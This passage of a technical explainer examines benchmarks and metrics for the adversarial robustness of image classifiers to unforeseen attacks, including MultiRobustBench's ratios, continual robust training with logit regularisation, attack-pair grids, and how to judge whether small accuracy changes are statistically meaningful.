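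These budgets limit each attack's own settings, so "medium" does not mean equal difficulty across attacks. In Dai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table, which uses the medium budget for all eight attacks, the specialists score 93% under Wood and 73% under JPEG.

UA2 takes little compute and doesn't require training specialists, but like any average, it can hide complete failure under some attacks. On ImageNet, Kaufmann and colleagues report a UA2 of 19.2% for a large undefended network, ConvNeXt-V2-large, which scored 0.0% under both JPEG and ℓ∞ noise. A ResNet-50 trained on ℓ2 noise scored 39.7% under JPEG and 34.1% under ℓ∞ noise, but its UA2 was 13.9%. The undefended network had the higher UA2 mainly because of its scores under Elastic, Wood and Gabor. It is also a larger and newer design, so this comparison doesn't show that adversarial training is useless.

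The CIFAR-10 results help explain why the earlier studies disagreed about which noise is better for training. The answer seems to depend on the training budgets. A model trained on ℓ2 noise with a budget of 1 had a UA2 of 45.8%, compared with 41.5% for one trained on ℓ∞ noise at 8/255. Dai and colleagues trained with half that ℓ2 budget, and their results show the opposite order. The mean over the same eight attacks, calculated from their table, is 49.6% after ℓ2 training and 51.4% after ℓ∞ training.

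Those figures also show that scores are hard to compare across papers. Both groups tested WideResNet-28-10 networks trained on ℓ∞ noise at 8/255 and used the medium budgets, but one group reports an average of about 41% and the other about 51%. The training recipes or the attack settings may differ. This 10-point gap is larger than most of the differences between defences that the scores are meant to measure.

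### MultiRobustBench

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tests 16 published CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at many strengths. The attacks are ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise, StAdv, ReColor, Elastic, two versions of JPEG, and an attack limited by LPIPS, which measures how different two images look by comparing a trained network's internal responses to them. Sihui Dai is the first author of both this benchmark and the 2025 study of continual training.

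Each attack type has 20 strengths, which makes 180 attacks and 2,880 evaluations. The ℓ2 budgets, for example, rise from 0.125 to 2.5. To save time, the researchers search for the smallest budget that fools the model on each image, then use the results to work out the model's accuracy at all 20 strengths.

For every attack P, they also train three ResNet-18 networks on P and average their accuracies. This average, acc*(P), serves as the reference. The competitiveness ratio of a model h comes in two forms:

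average ratio = 100 × mean over all P of acc(h, P) / acc*(P)

worst ratio = 100 × minimum over all P of acc(h, P) / acc*(P)

The invented model in the earlier example has a UAR of 62.5, but its six ratios average 51.5 and the lowest is 0. UAR is higher because it adds up the accuracies before dividing, so budgets at which even specialists have low accuracy affect it little, whereas the average ratio weights every budget equally.

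The two rankings have different leaders:

| Rank | By average ratio | Score | Clean accuracy | By worst ratio | Score | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noise generation, with extra data | 67.76 | 88.87% | Perceptual training with variation regularisation | 3.30 | 72.47% |
| 2 | ℓ2 training, with a million synthetic images | 65.44 | 91.79% | Perceptual training | 3.04 | 71.58% |
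| 3 | Noise generation, without extra data | 63.54 | 81.45% | Manifold regularisation | 2.47 | 72.14% |

Noise generation trains a model on an ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attack chosen at random for each image, and adds noise from a second, learned network. Perceptual training uses attacks limited by LPIPS. Variation regularisation penalises a model when two altered versions of an image produce different outputs. Manifold regularisation uses random noise instead of attacks.

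The three leaders by worst ratio ranked fourth to sixth by average ratio and had the lowest clean accuracies of all 16 models. Dai and colleagues conclude that research had made progress on average robustness, but that every defence did worse than random guessing against its worst attack. Guessing among ten classes would give 10% accuracy, while a worst ratio of 3.30 means the model classified at most 3.3% of images correctly under some attack.

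These rankings are from 2023. Noise generation also did well on the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-UA, where Kaufmann and colleagues found a UA2 of 51.1% for it and 39.8% for an ℓ∞-trained model. Because the two benchmarks use different attacks and formulas, their agreement is better evidence than either ranking alone.

### The stability constant

MultiRobustBench's second score, the stability constant, measures whether a model's accuracy drops sharply when it faces an unfamiliar attack of similar difficulty. The difficulty s(P) is the error rate of the ResNet-18 networks trained on P. The constant is the largest value of

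| acc(h, P₁) − acc(h, P₂) | / | s(P₁) − s(P₂) |

where P₁ is an attack the defender trained on (or no attack), P₂ is any other attack in the benchmark, and their difficulties differ by at most 3 percentage points. Lower is better. Suppose specialists have an error rate of 30% under P₁ and 32% under P₂, while the model scores 70% and 40%. The constant for this pair is 30/2 = 15.

The constant can become very large when two attacks are almost equally difficult. If the specialists' error under P₂ were 30.01%, the same 30-point drop would give a constant of 3,000. The published values for the two perceptually trained models are similarly large, at 4,947 and 5,823. Two accuracies can differ by at most 100 points, so a value of 5,823 requires a difference in difficulty of less than 0.02 points, or fewer than two of the 10,000 test images. Differences between training runs are probably larger than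 that. The constant may therefore depend more on which two attacks happen to have nearly equal reference errors than on how robust the model is to new attacks.

The constant is also hard to compare across defences. Dai and colleagues advise comparing only models trained on the same threat model, because a different training attack changes the pairs that enter the formula. Manifold regularisation has a constant of just 1.75, but it was trained without attacks, so the formula only compares its clean accuracy with its accuracy under very weak attacks. Its constant falls to 0 with a limit of 1 point instead of 3, but neither figure means the model is robust.

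### What the scores depend on

A useless classifier can have a higher worst ratio than the leading defence. One that labels every image "cat" gets 10% of CIFAR-10 right under every possible attack. Since the reference accuracy can't exceed 100%, its worst ratio is at least 10, three times that of the leading defence. Dai and colleagues saw a related effect during training, when the worst ratio fell quickly as their ℓ2- and ℓ∞-trained networks moved from random guessing to real classification. A small difference in worst ratio between two models that both score below 4 is therefore a weak reason to choose the higher-scoring one, especially if its clean accuracy is nearly 20 points lower.

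A single type of attack can also determine the result. When the researchers trained a perceptual model for longer, its worst ratio improved for every type of attack except Elastic, but its overall worst ratio fell. Without Elastic in the benchmark, longer training would have looked better on both measures.

The average ratio depends on the mix of attacks. Five of MultiRobustBench's nine types add noise, either to the pixels or to the image's JPEG form, which favours models trained on noise. The CIFAR-10 transfer table shows how much the mix can matter. These are average ratios calculated from that table, with the specialist on the diagonal as the reference:

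| Trained on | Over ℓ∞, JPEG and ReColor | Over Snow, Elastic and Wood |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 65 | 53 |
| StAdv | 8 | 81 |

Either model can score much higher than the other, depending on the set of attacks, and the formula doesn't determine which set is right. That choice depends on what attackers are likely to do, so a ranking is most informative when it includes the score for each attack. MultiRobustBench's website publishes these scores and lets users choose their own set of attacks.

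The reference model matters too. If someone finds a better way to train specialists, every defence's ratio falls, although none of the defences has changed. The order can change as well. Take two defences and two attacks, with a reference accuracy of 80% under the first attack and 30% under the second:

| | Under attack 1 | Under attack 2 | Average ratio, old reference | Average ratio, new reference |
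|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 60% | 20% | 70.8 | 54.2 |
| Defence B | 40% | 30% | 75.0 | 50.0 |

Defence B leads at first, but defence A overtakes it when a better specialist raises the reference for attack 2 from 30% to 60%. The ranking can change in this way under mUAR because mUAR averages over several attacks. It can't change under UAR for a single attack, because every model's score has the same denominator.

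A reference that is too low makes defences look better than they are. This is a risk at large budgets, where specialists can be hard to train, and the 2019 experiments left out the largest ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets on CIFAR-10 for this reason. Ratios can also exceed 100 when a defence uses a larger network than the reference. Dai and colleagues accept this because they wanted their scores to reflect better network designs, but the ratio therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of a training method. Scores from different years can be compared only if they use the same reference models.

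### Do large budgets preserve the true label?

All these scores count an error against the model, which is fair only if the altered image still matches its label. For ℓ∞ noise, the upper limit is a budget of 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1, because an attacker can then turn every image into the same flat grey, and no classifier can do better than guessing. Published budgets are well below this. The largest is about 0.1 in MultiRobustBench and 32/255, or about 0.13, in the 2019 benchmark. In OpenAI's summary of the 2019 work, Kaufmann and colleagues show an image altered at 32/255 that a person can still classify.

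An alteration can be visible and still preserve the label, as long as people can still name the object. Snow or coloured polygons, for example, can be obvious and still leave a dog recognisable. *Position* (2024) notes that most research on unforeseen attacks deals with alterations that people can't see.

A specialist's accuracy can't show whether people can still read the images, because the specialist might learn to recognise some trace of the original that people can't use. The 2019 rules for choosing budgets allow for this by ending the range when images start to confuse people, even if specialists still do well.

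Kaufmann and colleagues ran the most direct check, a labelling study on images from 200 ImageNet classes. Four paid raters either chose each image's label from a list or marked the image as too corrupted, and the study used the majority answer.

| Images | Correct | Corrupted or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.4% | 4.2% |
| Gabor | 93.4% | 4.0% |
| JPEG | 93.4% | 0.6% |
| Kaleidoscope | 93.0% | 6.2% |
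| Pixel | 92.6% | 1.8% |
| Elastic | 92.0% | 2.0% |
| Wood | 91.4% | 1.8% |
| Snow | 90.0% | 3.2% |
| Glitch | 80.2% | 16.0% |

People did almost as well under seven of the eight attacks as on unaltered images, but Glitch left about one image in six too damaged to label. A model that fails on those images may not be making a mistake that a person would avoid. This hardly affects the ImageNet rankings so far, since the listed models all score below 25% under Glitch, but it would matter for a model close to human performance.

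The study was meant to validate the medium budgets on ImageNet. It doesn't cover the high budgets, which Dai and colleagues use in some of their 2025 fine-tuning experiments. It also doesn't cover CIFAR-10, where the images are tiny and three of the eight attacks have different low or medium budgets. On CIFAR-10, MultiRobustBench goes up to five times the usual ℓ2 budget and about three times the usual ℓ∞ budget, and provides sample images at each strength instead of a human study. Models may score low at the top of those ranges partly because people would also get some of the images wrong.

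## How does a grid of initial and new attacks work?

Researchers can use an attack-pair grid to study what happens when a defender updates a model for a new attack. Transfer tables and benchmark scores, by contrast, describe a model that stays the same after training. Each row of the grid is an initial attack, which the model trains on first, and each column is a new attack, which it trains on later in a short round of further training called fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues included 144-cell grids of this kind in their 2025 study of continual training.

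### The goal: continual adaptive robustness

The defender's goal in this setting is continual adaptive robustness, a term from *Position*. The 2025 study defines it with three numbers. The grace period, Δt, is the time the defender has to recover from a new attack. During that time the model's loss may be as high as δ_unknown, and afterward it must stay at or below a stricter limit, δ_known. To calculate the loss, the defender takes each image's loss under the most damaging attack known so far, then averages over the images. If a mistake counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, this loss is 100% minus the union accuracy.

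Suppose a defender allows one day for recovery, with an error rate of up to 80% during that day and 50% afterwards. The ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 model described earlier has 2.08% accuracy under StAdv, so its union error is at least 97.9% when StAdv becomes known. It therefore exceeds the 80% limit before the defender can update it. Fine-tuning on both attacks took Dai and colleagues four hours and raised union accuracy to 51.32%, just enough to meet the 50% error limit. To satisfy both limits, a model needs some robustness to attacks it wasn't trained on and a quick way to gain more.

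The original definition in *Position* also limits the error on unaltered images. The 2025 definition drops this condition, so a defence could lose accuracy on these images and still meet the newer definition.

Both versions assume that the defender knows how the new attack works and can run it on labelled training images. This is realistic when a research group publishes an attack or a company's own security team finds one. *Position* treats this setting as a simplified version of a harder goal, adversarial resilience, in which the defender sees only the altered images that arrive after deployment, without their labels or originals. An attacker could also plant misleading images to spoil the update.

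### Continual robust training and its fine-tuning rules

Continual robust training is a compromise between retraining from scratch for every new attack and never updating the model. Dai and colleagues adversarially train a model on the initial attack for 100 epochs, then fine-tune it for 10 epochs when a new attack appears. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, starts at 0.1 in initial training and 0.001 in fine-tuning.

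The defender also needs a rule for choosing which attack to use during fine-tuning. One such rule comes from Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*. It picks one attack at random for each batch of images, and attacks that currently fool the model more often get a higher chance:

probability of attack A = err(A) / sum of err over all known attacks

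Here err(A) is a running average of the model's loss under A. If the running error is 30% under the initial attack and 98% under the new one, the new attack gets 98/128, or 77%, of the batches. If the errors later reach 40% and 45%, the new attack's share falls to 53%. Training therefore uses mostly the new attack at first, then more of the initial attack as the model starts to lose resistance to it.

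| Rule | What the model trains on | Includes earlier attacks? | Cost as attacks accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | the new attack, on every image | no | about the same |
| Worst attack per image | whichever known attack gives the highest loss on that image | yes | grows with the number of attacks |
| Croce and Hein's sampling | one attack per batch, chosen in proportion to current error | yes | about the same |

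Replay means training on earlier attacks again. It is easier here than in many other forms of continual learning because a defender who knows how an attack works can always run it again. In those other forms, old training data may no longer be available.

Croce and Hein designed their method for noise attacks such as ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and showed that training on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ noise is enough to gain robustness to the whole family. This geometric shortcut doesn't extend to attacks that add snow or bend the image, so Dai and colleagues keep the sampling rule but apply it to every known attack. The rule may work less well in this setting, because if the model can't learn to resist some attack, its error on that attack stays high and the rule keeps assigning most of the batches to it.

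### A bound on the gap between two attacks

Replay costs training time and doesn't always preserve robustness, so Dai and colleagues looked for a property that would help a model resist several attacks at once. Their Theorem 3.1 concerns the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to each class before choosing a label. Write h(x) for the list of logits for image x. The farthest that attack 1 can move them is

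r₁(x) = maximum over permitted x′ of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂

where ‖·‖₂ is the ℓ2 size of the change. Define r₂(x) in the same way for attack 2. Let L₁ and L₂ be the model's expected losses under the two attacks, with L₁ the larger. Then, for n randomly drawn images and with probability at least 1 − ρ,

L₁ − L₂ ≤ M₁ × average of [ r₁(xᵢ) + r₂(xᵢ) ] + D, where D = M₂ × √( ln(2/ρ) / 2n )

The loss changes by at most M₁ times the distance the logits move, and M₂ is the largest value the loss can take. In words, if neither attack can move the model's logits far, its losses under the two attacks must be similar.

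The proof has four steps:

1. Take one image and the two altered versions that the attacks produce, x′ and x″. Their losses differ by at most M₁ × ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂.
2. Going from h(x′) to h(x″) by way of h(x) can't be shorter than going directly. The distance is therefore at most ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂ + ‖h(x″) − h(x)‖₂.
3. These two distances can't exceed r₁(x) and r₂(x), which are maxima over all permitted alterations.
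4. Average over the n images. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far a sample average can stray from the true average, supplies the extra term D.

The argument doesn't require one threat model to contain the other, so it can apply to pairs as different as Snow and StAdv. A corollary, proved in almost the same way, bounds the gap between union loss and clean loss. Dai and colleagues feature that version in their conference slides.

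The fourth step has a small error. The difference between two losses can lie between −M₂ and M₂, a range of 2M₂, but the proof uses a range of M₂. The term D should therefore be twice as large. For 10,000 images, 95% confidence and a maximum loss of 1, it rises from about 0.014 to 0.027. This doesn't affect the part of the bound that motivates the new training method.

Without further assumptions, the theorem applies to neither accuracy nor cross-entropy, the usual training loss, because it needs a loss with both a finite M₁ and a fixed maximum. Accuracy counts each image as right or wrong, so its loss jumps from 0 to 1 when the predicted label changes, and no finite M₁ can bound that jump. Cross-entropy has a finite M₁ but no fixed maximum.

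The theorem also limits only the gap between two losses, both of which could be high. A classifier that gives every image the same scores, like the one that always answers "cat", has r₁ = r₂ = 0 and no gap, but it does no better than guessing. Small logit movements are useful only if the model also classifies well.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge a further limit: the bound compares two attacks on a single model. Forgetting involves two models, one before fine-tuning and one after. The change in loss under the initial attack can be split as follows:

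L₁(after) − L₁(before) = [ L₁(after) − L₂(after) ] + [ L₂(after) − L₁(before) ]

The theorem bounds the first bracket, which compares two attacks on the fine-tuned model. It gives no bound on the second, which depends on how well fine-tuning worked against the new attack. Small logit movements therefore can't guarantee that a model keeps its earlier robustness.

### Turning the bound into a penalty

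The bound suggests training the model so that attacks move its logits less. Dai and colleagues do this with adversarial ℓ2 regularisation, or ALR, which adds a penalty to the usual adversarial training loss:

total loss = adversarial training loss + λ × average of r(xᵢ)

Here r is the distance defined above for the attack in use, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The "ℓ2" in the name refers to the distance between logits, so ALR also works with attacks that aren't based on ℓ2 noise. With StAdv, for example, the trainer searches for the pixel displacement that moves the logits farthest. Finding the true maximum would be slow, so the trainer takes only one search step. During initial training, the penalty can reduce r only for the initial attack, because the defender doesn't yet know the others. Experiments are needed to determine whether it also reduces the effect of other attacks.

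The study compares ALR with three alternatives. One is variation regularisation, which compares two altered versions of an image with each other. Its exact value always lies between one and two times that of ALR. The other two add random noise, either uniform or Gaussian, and penalise the resulting movement of the logits. They take less compute because they need no search, but random noise rarely points in the direction that moves the logits most.

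Dai and colleagues fine-tuned ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 models for StAdv over 25 epochs. The gap between union and clean loss rose along with the logit distances, and both stayed lower with regularisation. Union loss itself also fell with regularisation and rose without it. This is a correlation in one pair of attacks, and the grids test the idea on many more pairs.

### Building the 144-cell grid

*Position* warns that an evaluation with one fixed order of attacks may be unfair, since a method may adapt more easily in that order than in another. A grid avoids this problem for pairs by including both orders, such as Snow after StAdv and StAdv after Snow, but it doesn't cover longer sequences. Twelve attacks can form 11,880 sequences of four different attacks, and Dai and colleagues tested two of them in separate experiments.

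They built their grids on ImageNette with ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50 network. For ALR in fine-tuning, the procedure is:

1. Adversarially train 12 initial models, one for each of the twelve attacks, without regularisation.
2. Fine-tune a copy of each model for each of the 12 new attacks, using Croce and Hein's sampling on the initial and new attacks. This gives 144 models.
3. Repeat the fine-tuning from the same 12 starting models with ALR at λ = 0.5, for another 144 models.
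4. Test all 288 fine-tuned models on unaltered images and under their own initial and new attacks.
5. For each pair, subtract the accuracy without ALR from the accuracy with ALR.

The full procedure takes 300 training runs. It produces five panels of 144 cells each, showing the change in union accuracy, average accuracy, accuracy under the initial attack, accuracy under the new attack, and clean accuracy. Union and average accuracy cover only the two attacks in the pair, so high union accuracy doesn't mean the model is robust to the other ten.

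On the diagonal, the initial and new attacks are of the same type. Fine-tuning on exactly the same attack would add nothing new, so the new attack has a larger budget:

| Attack | Initial budget on ImageNette | Larger budget listed for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 12/255 |
| StAdv | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| ReColor | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| The eight ImageNet-UA attacks | medium | high |

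In the ℓ2 row, the "larger" budget is the same as the initial one, though it would be larger on CIFAR-10, where the initial ℓ2 budget is 0.5. So either the diagonal ℓ2 cell repeats the initial attack or the paper doesn't list the budget it used there.

The diagonal cells measure how well a defender can extend a defence to a larger noise budget. Unlike the other cells, they can't reveal a conflict between different kinds of attack. Every alteration allowed at a small budget is also allowed at a larger one, so a model that resists the stronger attack must also resist the weaker one. True union accuracy in these cells therefore equals accuracy under the new attack.

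### Results with and without regularisation

ALR raised union accuracy for most pairs. The largest gain Dai and colleagues describe is 8.66 percentage points, for a model first trained on StAdv and then fine-tuned for Kaleidoscope. The gain was 7.85 points for a model that went from ℓ2 noise to Snow. Elsewhere, however, they give the maximum as 7.85 points or about 7.

In the other panels, ALR improved average accuracy and accuracy under the new attack for many pairs, but clearly reduced clean accuracy. Accuracy under the initial attack showed no clear trend across pairs, though it generally fell when the new attack was ℓ∞ noise. The theory suggested that regularisation would help preserve robustness to the earlier attack, but in these grids it more consistently helped the model learn robustness to the new one.

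Variation regularisation also raised union accuracy in some cells, but less consistently. In fine-tuning, the two kinds of random noise generally lowered union accuracy, average accuracy and accuracy under each attack in the pair.

The noise penalties do harm in fine-tuning, although the same penalties help in initial training. When Dai and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models on ℓ∞ noise, uniform-noise regularisation raised union accuracy over all twelve attacks from 1.31% to 8.36%, but lowered accuracy under ℓ∞ noise from 50.98% to 40.59%. An attack-pair grid tests only the two attacks used in training, so it shows this loss but misses any gain in robustness to other attacks. The comparison between penalties also depends on their strengths, since the fine-tuning grids used one value of λ for each and a weaker noise penalty might do less damage.

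In a second set of grids, Dai and colleagues regularised initial training instead of fine-tuning. For most pairs of attacks, this improved union accuracy, average accuracy and accuracy under each attack. ALR and variation regularisation gave more consistent gains than random noise. One likely reason for the gains is that a regularised initial model already resists the new attack somewhat, so it needs less improvement from fine-tuning. ALR largely preserved clean accuracy, except when the initial attack was StAdv. These results favour regularising initial training if a defender can regularise only one stage.

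### What a single cell means

Dai and colleagues colour a cell green if accuracy rises by at least 1 point and red if it falls by at least 1 point. It is easy to read green as "robustness carried over" or "the model didn't forget", but each cell compares two ways of fine-tuning the same initial model. Suppose one pair gave these results:

| | Under the initial attack | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
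| Before fine-tuning | 80% | 5% |
| After fine-tuning without ALR | 50% | 60% |
| After fine-tuning with ALR | 54% | 63% |
| Value in the grid | +4 | +3 |

Both cells would be green, although training on the initial attack gave the model almost no protection against the new one and fine-tuning lowered its accuracy under the initial attack by 26 points even with ALR. A cell can also be red when the model has lost no accuracy, for example if accuracy under the initial attack rose from 80% to 83% without ALR but only to 81% with it.

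For example, in the first step of one four-attack CIFAR-10 sequence, two ℓ2-trained models learned StAdv with replay. Afterward, accuracy under ℓ2 noise was 57.88% for the model without ALR and 59.18% for the model with ALR at both stages. The 1.3-point difference would count as green, but both models had started near 70% and lost more than 10 points.

Both halves of the fine-tuning grid use replay, so the grid can't show how much a model loses when it trains only on the newest attack, or how much of that loss replay prevents. Dai and colleagues built the grid to help decide whether to add ALR to a particular fine-tuning method, and it provides good evidence for that decision.

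### Grids that would measure transfer and forgetting

Answering other questions requires different subtractions. In the table below, A is the initial attack and B is the new one. The counts assume one run per model and exclude the diagonal, which leaves 132 ordered pairs.

| Question | Value in each cell | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Does ALR improve fine-tuning? | accuracy with ALR minus accuracy without it | 12 + 264 = 276 |
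| Does training on A already protect against B? | under B: model trained on A minus undefended model | 12 + 1 = 13 |
| Does training on A make B easier to learn? | under B: A-trained model fine-tuned on B minus undefended model fine-tuned on B | 13 + 132 + 12 = 157 |
| How much resistance to A does the update cost? | under A: model before fine-tuning minus model after it | 12 + 132 = 144 |
| How much of the loss is due to learning in sequence? | under A: model trained jointly on A and B minus fine-tuned model | 12 + 132 + 66 = 210 |

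The 13-run grid is an ordinary transfer table with the undefended model's scores subtracted. It measures robustness before any fine-tuning.

Initial training on attack A can also help a model learn to resist attack B faster, which a transfer table doesn't show. The 157-run grid would measure this head start by comparing the model with an undefended one that gets the same fine-tuning. Both models should train on B alone, because replaying A would mix the effect of continued training on A with the effect of the starting point. There is evidence that the starting point matters for noise attacks. Croce and Hein fine-tuned several CIFAR-10 networks for three epochs to resist ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise together. Networks that already resisted one kind of noise came close to the results of full training, while an undefended network ended with much lower clean and union accuracy.

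Dai and colleagues' 144-run experiment already includes the models needed to measure forgetting, namely the 12 initial models and a version of each fine-tuned with replay but without ALR. Publishing the models' accuracies alongside the differences would show how much resistance each update removed.

Forgetting accounts for only part of that loss. Some of it may come from a conflict between the two attacks that would also hold back a model trained on both from the start. The 210-run grid separates forgetting from conflict by adding jointly trained models. The 132 cells need only 66 of these, because joint training has no order and the same model serves for A then B and for B then A.

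Several of these grids can share models. If fine-tuning uses only the newest attack, the four new grids together need 13 initial models, 144 fine-tuned models and 66 jointly trained models, or 223 runs. That is fewer than the 300 runs used for the published ALR grid, but joint training takes far longer than fine-tuning. At 100 epochs for each full training run and 10 for each fine-tuning run, the four grids would take 9,340 epochs, compared with 4,080 for the published one.

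Accuracy can also stay the same while the images on which a model resists an attack change. Suppose a model classifies 700 of 1,000 images correctly under attack A both before and after an update, but it now misclassifies 100 of the original 700 and correctly classifies 100 others. The accuracy grid would show no loss, although an attacker could exploit 100 images that were safe before. *Robustness Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* describes this kind of regression and proposes fine-tuning that tries to preserve robustness on the images where the model already resisted attack. For each attack pair in the grid, an evaluator could record the share of images on which the model resisted the attack before the update but not after. This requires no extra training runs, only a record of the result for each image.

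## How large must a change in accuracy be before it counts?

Dai and colleagues colour a grid cell when ALR changes accuracy by at least 1 percentage point. They give no measure of spread, so readers have to work out how often chance alone would produce a change that large.

The number of images in a 1-point change depends on the size of the test set. ImageNette's validation set has 3,925 images, so 1 point is about 39 images, and a cell needs a net change of 40 to reach the threshold. With the older split of 500 images, 1 point would be 5 images. The published figures fit the larger set. For example, the 8.66-point gain for StAdv followed by Kaleidoscope is 340 images out of 3,925, and no whole number of images out of 500 gives 8.66%.

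### The standard error of a difference

Suppose two models face the same attack on the same n images. Give each image a score of +1 if only the ALR model classifies it correctly, −1 if only the other model does, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The change in accuracy, Δ, is the mean of these scores. Let q be the share of images on which exactly one model is right. The squared scores average q, so their variance is q − Δ², and

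standard error of Δ = √( (q − Δ²) / n )

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in Δ. If the models are equally good, Δ² is tiny and the formula reduces to √(q/n). On ImageNette, that is 0.50 points if the models disagree on 10% of images and 0.71 points if they disagree on 20%. Testing both models on the same images makes the standard error much smaller. It would be 1.03 points if two models with 70% accuracy were each tested on a separate set of 3,925 images.

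At 10% disagreement, a 1-point change is about two standard errors, and chance produces a change at least that large, in either direction, about 5% of the time. At 20% disagreement, this happens 16% of the time. If ALR had no effect on any pair, a grid of 144 cells would therefore contain about 7 coloured cells at 10% disagreement and 23 at 20%, with green and red equally likely. The 1-point threshold is much stricter on CIFAR-10's 10,000 images, where the expected numbers fall to 0.2 and 4.

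These figures assume that the test images are a random sample of the images that matter, that every pair of models has the same disagreement rate, and that the models are fixed. The paper doesn't report disagreement rates, so 10% and 20% are guesses. The higher guess may be closer, because *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports that robust models agree with one another less than ordinary models do, and that differences in accuracy don't explain this. But the two models in a grid cell start from the same initial model, which should make them more alike.

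The cells aren't independent either, because all twelve cells in a row share an initial model and all 144 share the same test images. The expected number of false colours is still 7 or 23, but the actual number can vary more from one grid to another, and false colours can cluster. An oddity in one initial model could turn much of its row green, so a green row is weaker evidence than twelve independent results.

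Image noise can't explain the main result. Most of the 144 cells for union accuracy are green, whereas chance would produce about 12 at 20% disagreement. The 8.66-point gain is about twelve standard errors. Cells with changes of 1 or 2 points are doubtful.

### Variation between training runs

The calculation so far leaves out a second source of chance, the random numbers used in training. These determine, for example, the order of the images and the starting points of attacks. A different seed, the number that determines the random sequence, gives a different model.

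Several papers report how much the accuracy of adversarially trained models varies between training runs. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports a standard deviation of 0.18 points in accuracy under PGD over five runs on CIFAR-10. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports 0.15 points, also over five runs, on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) found more variation over four seeds on CIFAR-10. For two training methods, the standard deviation was 0.41 to 0.74 points under single noise attacks, and 0.29 and 0.83 points for union accuracy.

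Randomness in the attack seems to matter much less. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (2021) repeated its attack four times on each of four fixed CIFAR-10 models and reported a standard deviation of about 0.01 points.

Let τ be the standard deviation of a model's true accuracy from one training run to the next. Both models in a comparison vary, so the chance error in their difference becomes

√( q/n + 2τ² )

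The table shows how many of 144 cells would then change by at least 1 point although the method has no effect:

| Spread between runs, τ | ImageNette, 10% disagreement | ImageNette, 20% | CIFAR-10, 10% | CIFAR-10, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 23 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.2 points | 12 | 28 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.5 points | 36 | 46 | 28 | 33 |

With a spread of 0.5 points between training runs, CIFAR-10 loses most of its advantage, because extra test images don't reduce that spread. This row may be too pessimistic for the published grids, because the measured spreads already include some image noise and come from full training runs, which may vary more than ten epochs of fine-tuning from a shared starting point.

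Accuracy under attacks outside training may vary far more. Dai and colleagues' paper has two sets of results for ℓ∞-trained models without regularisation on each dataset, one in the experiments on sequences of attacks and one in the experiments on initial training:

| Dataset | Test attack | Sequence experiments | Initial-training experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 51.44% | 50.98% |
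| CIFAR-10 | StAdv | 14.87% | 6.34% |
| ImageNette | ℓ∞ | 56.94% | 58.39% |
| ImageNette | StAdv | 61.32% | 43.49% |

The figures differ by less than 1.5 points under the attack used in training, but by 9 and 18 points under StAdv. The two sets of experiments used different versions of AutoAttack for ℓ∞ noise, and other settings may have differed too, so they aren't clean repeats. But if differences like these are common, repeated runs are even more important for transfer tables than for attack-pair grids, because most cells in a transfer table are for attacks the model never trained on.

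The spread across seeds measured for one kind of accuracy can't be assumed for another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.8 points over ten seeds, with 83 points between the best and worst. Certified robustness counts an input only if a proof shows that no permitted alteration changes the model's answer. The same paper cites a standard deviation of 0.1 points over 50 seeds for ordinary accuracy on ImageNet.

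### The Elastic-trained models

The clearest warning against relying on single runs comes from Dai and colleagues' Elastic-trained CIFAR-10 models, whose erratic accuracy under StAdv came from one model at each strength of ALR. Results under other attacks help to narrow down the cause:

| Strength of ALR, λ | Elastic | StAdv | ReColor | JPEG | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.47% | 7.50% | 7.92% | 11.20% | 1.32% |
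| 0.1 | 80.19% | 51.42% | 41.84% | 26.91% | 1.68% |
| 0.2 | 80.66% | 17.64% | 11.84% | 9.20% | 1.87% |
| 0.5 | 80.30% | 40.11% | 28.38% | 20.46% | 2.64% |

A researcher who tried only λ = 0.1 would have reported a gain of 44 points under StAdv, while one who tried only λ = 0.2 would have reported 10. The choice of test images can't account for this gap, because with 10,000 images the standard error of a difference is at most 1 point, even if two models disagree on every image. A fluke in the StAdv test is also unlikely to fully explain the gap. Accuracy under ReColor and JPEG rises and falls in the same pattern, so the models themselves seem to differ.

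Elastic training may produce quite different models depending on the seed, some of which happen to resist StAdv. The data are consistent with this but don't prove it. The penalty probably has some real effect, since for the ten models trained on attacks other than StAdv and Elastic, accuracy under StAdv was higher at λ = 0.5 than at 0, and it never fell by more than 0.2 points from one strength to the next. The effect could also be irregular for Elastic. With variation regularisation, the same row stays flat at 7.50%, 7.27%, 7.25% and 6.49%. The search for altered images may also have failed on some of the Elastic models, in which case their high scores would be wrong. Training five models at each strength would show whether the jumps come from λ or from the seed.

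### Testing one pair, and testing 144

McNemar's test is the standard way to compare two classifiers on the same images. It ignores every image that both get right or both get wrong. If the models are equally good, each remaining image is like a coin toss, equally likely to favour either one. With b images that only the first model gets right and c that only the second gets right, the test uses

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

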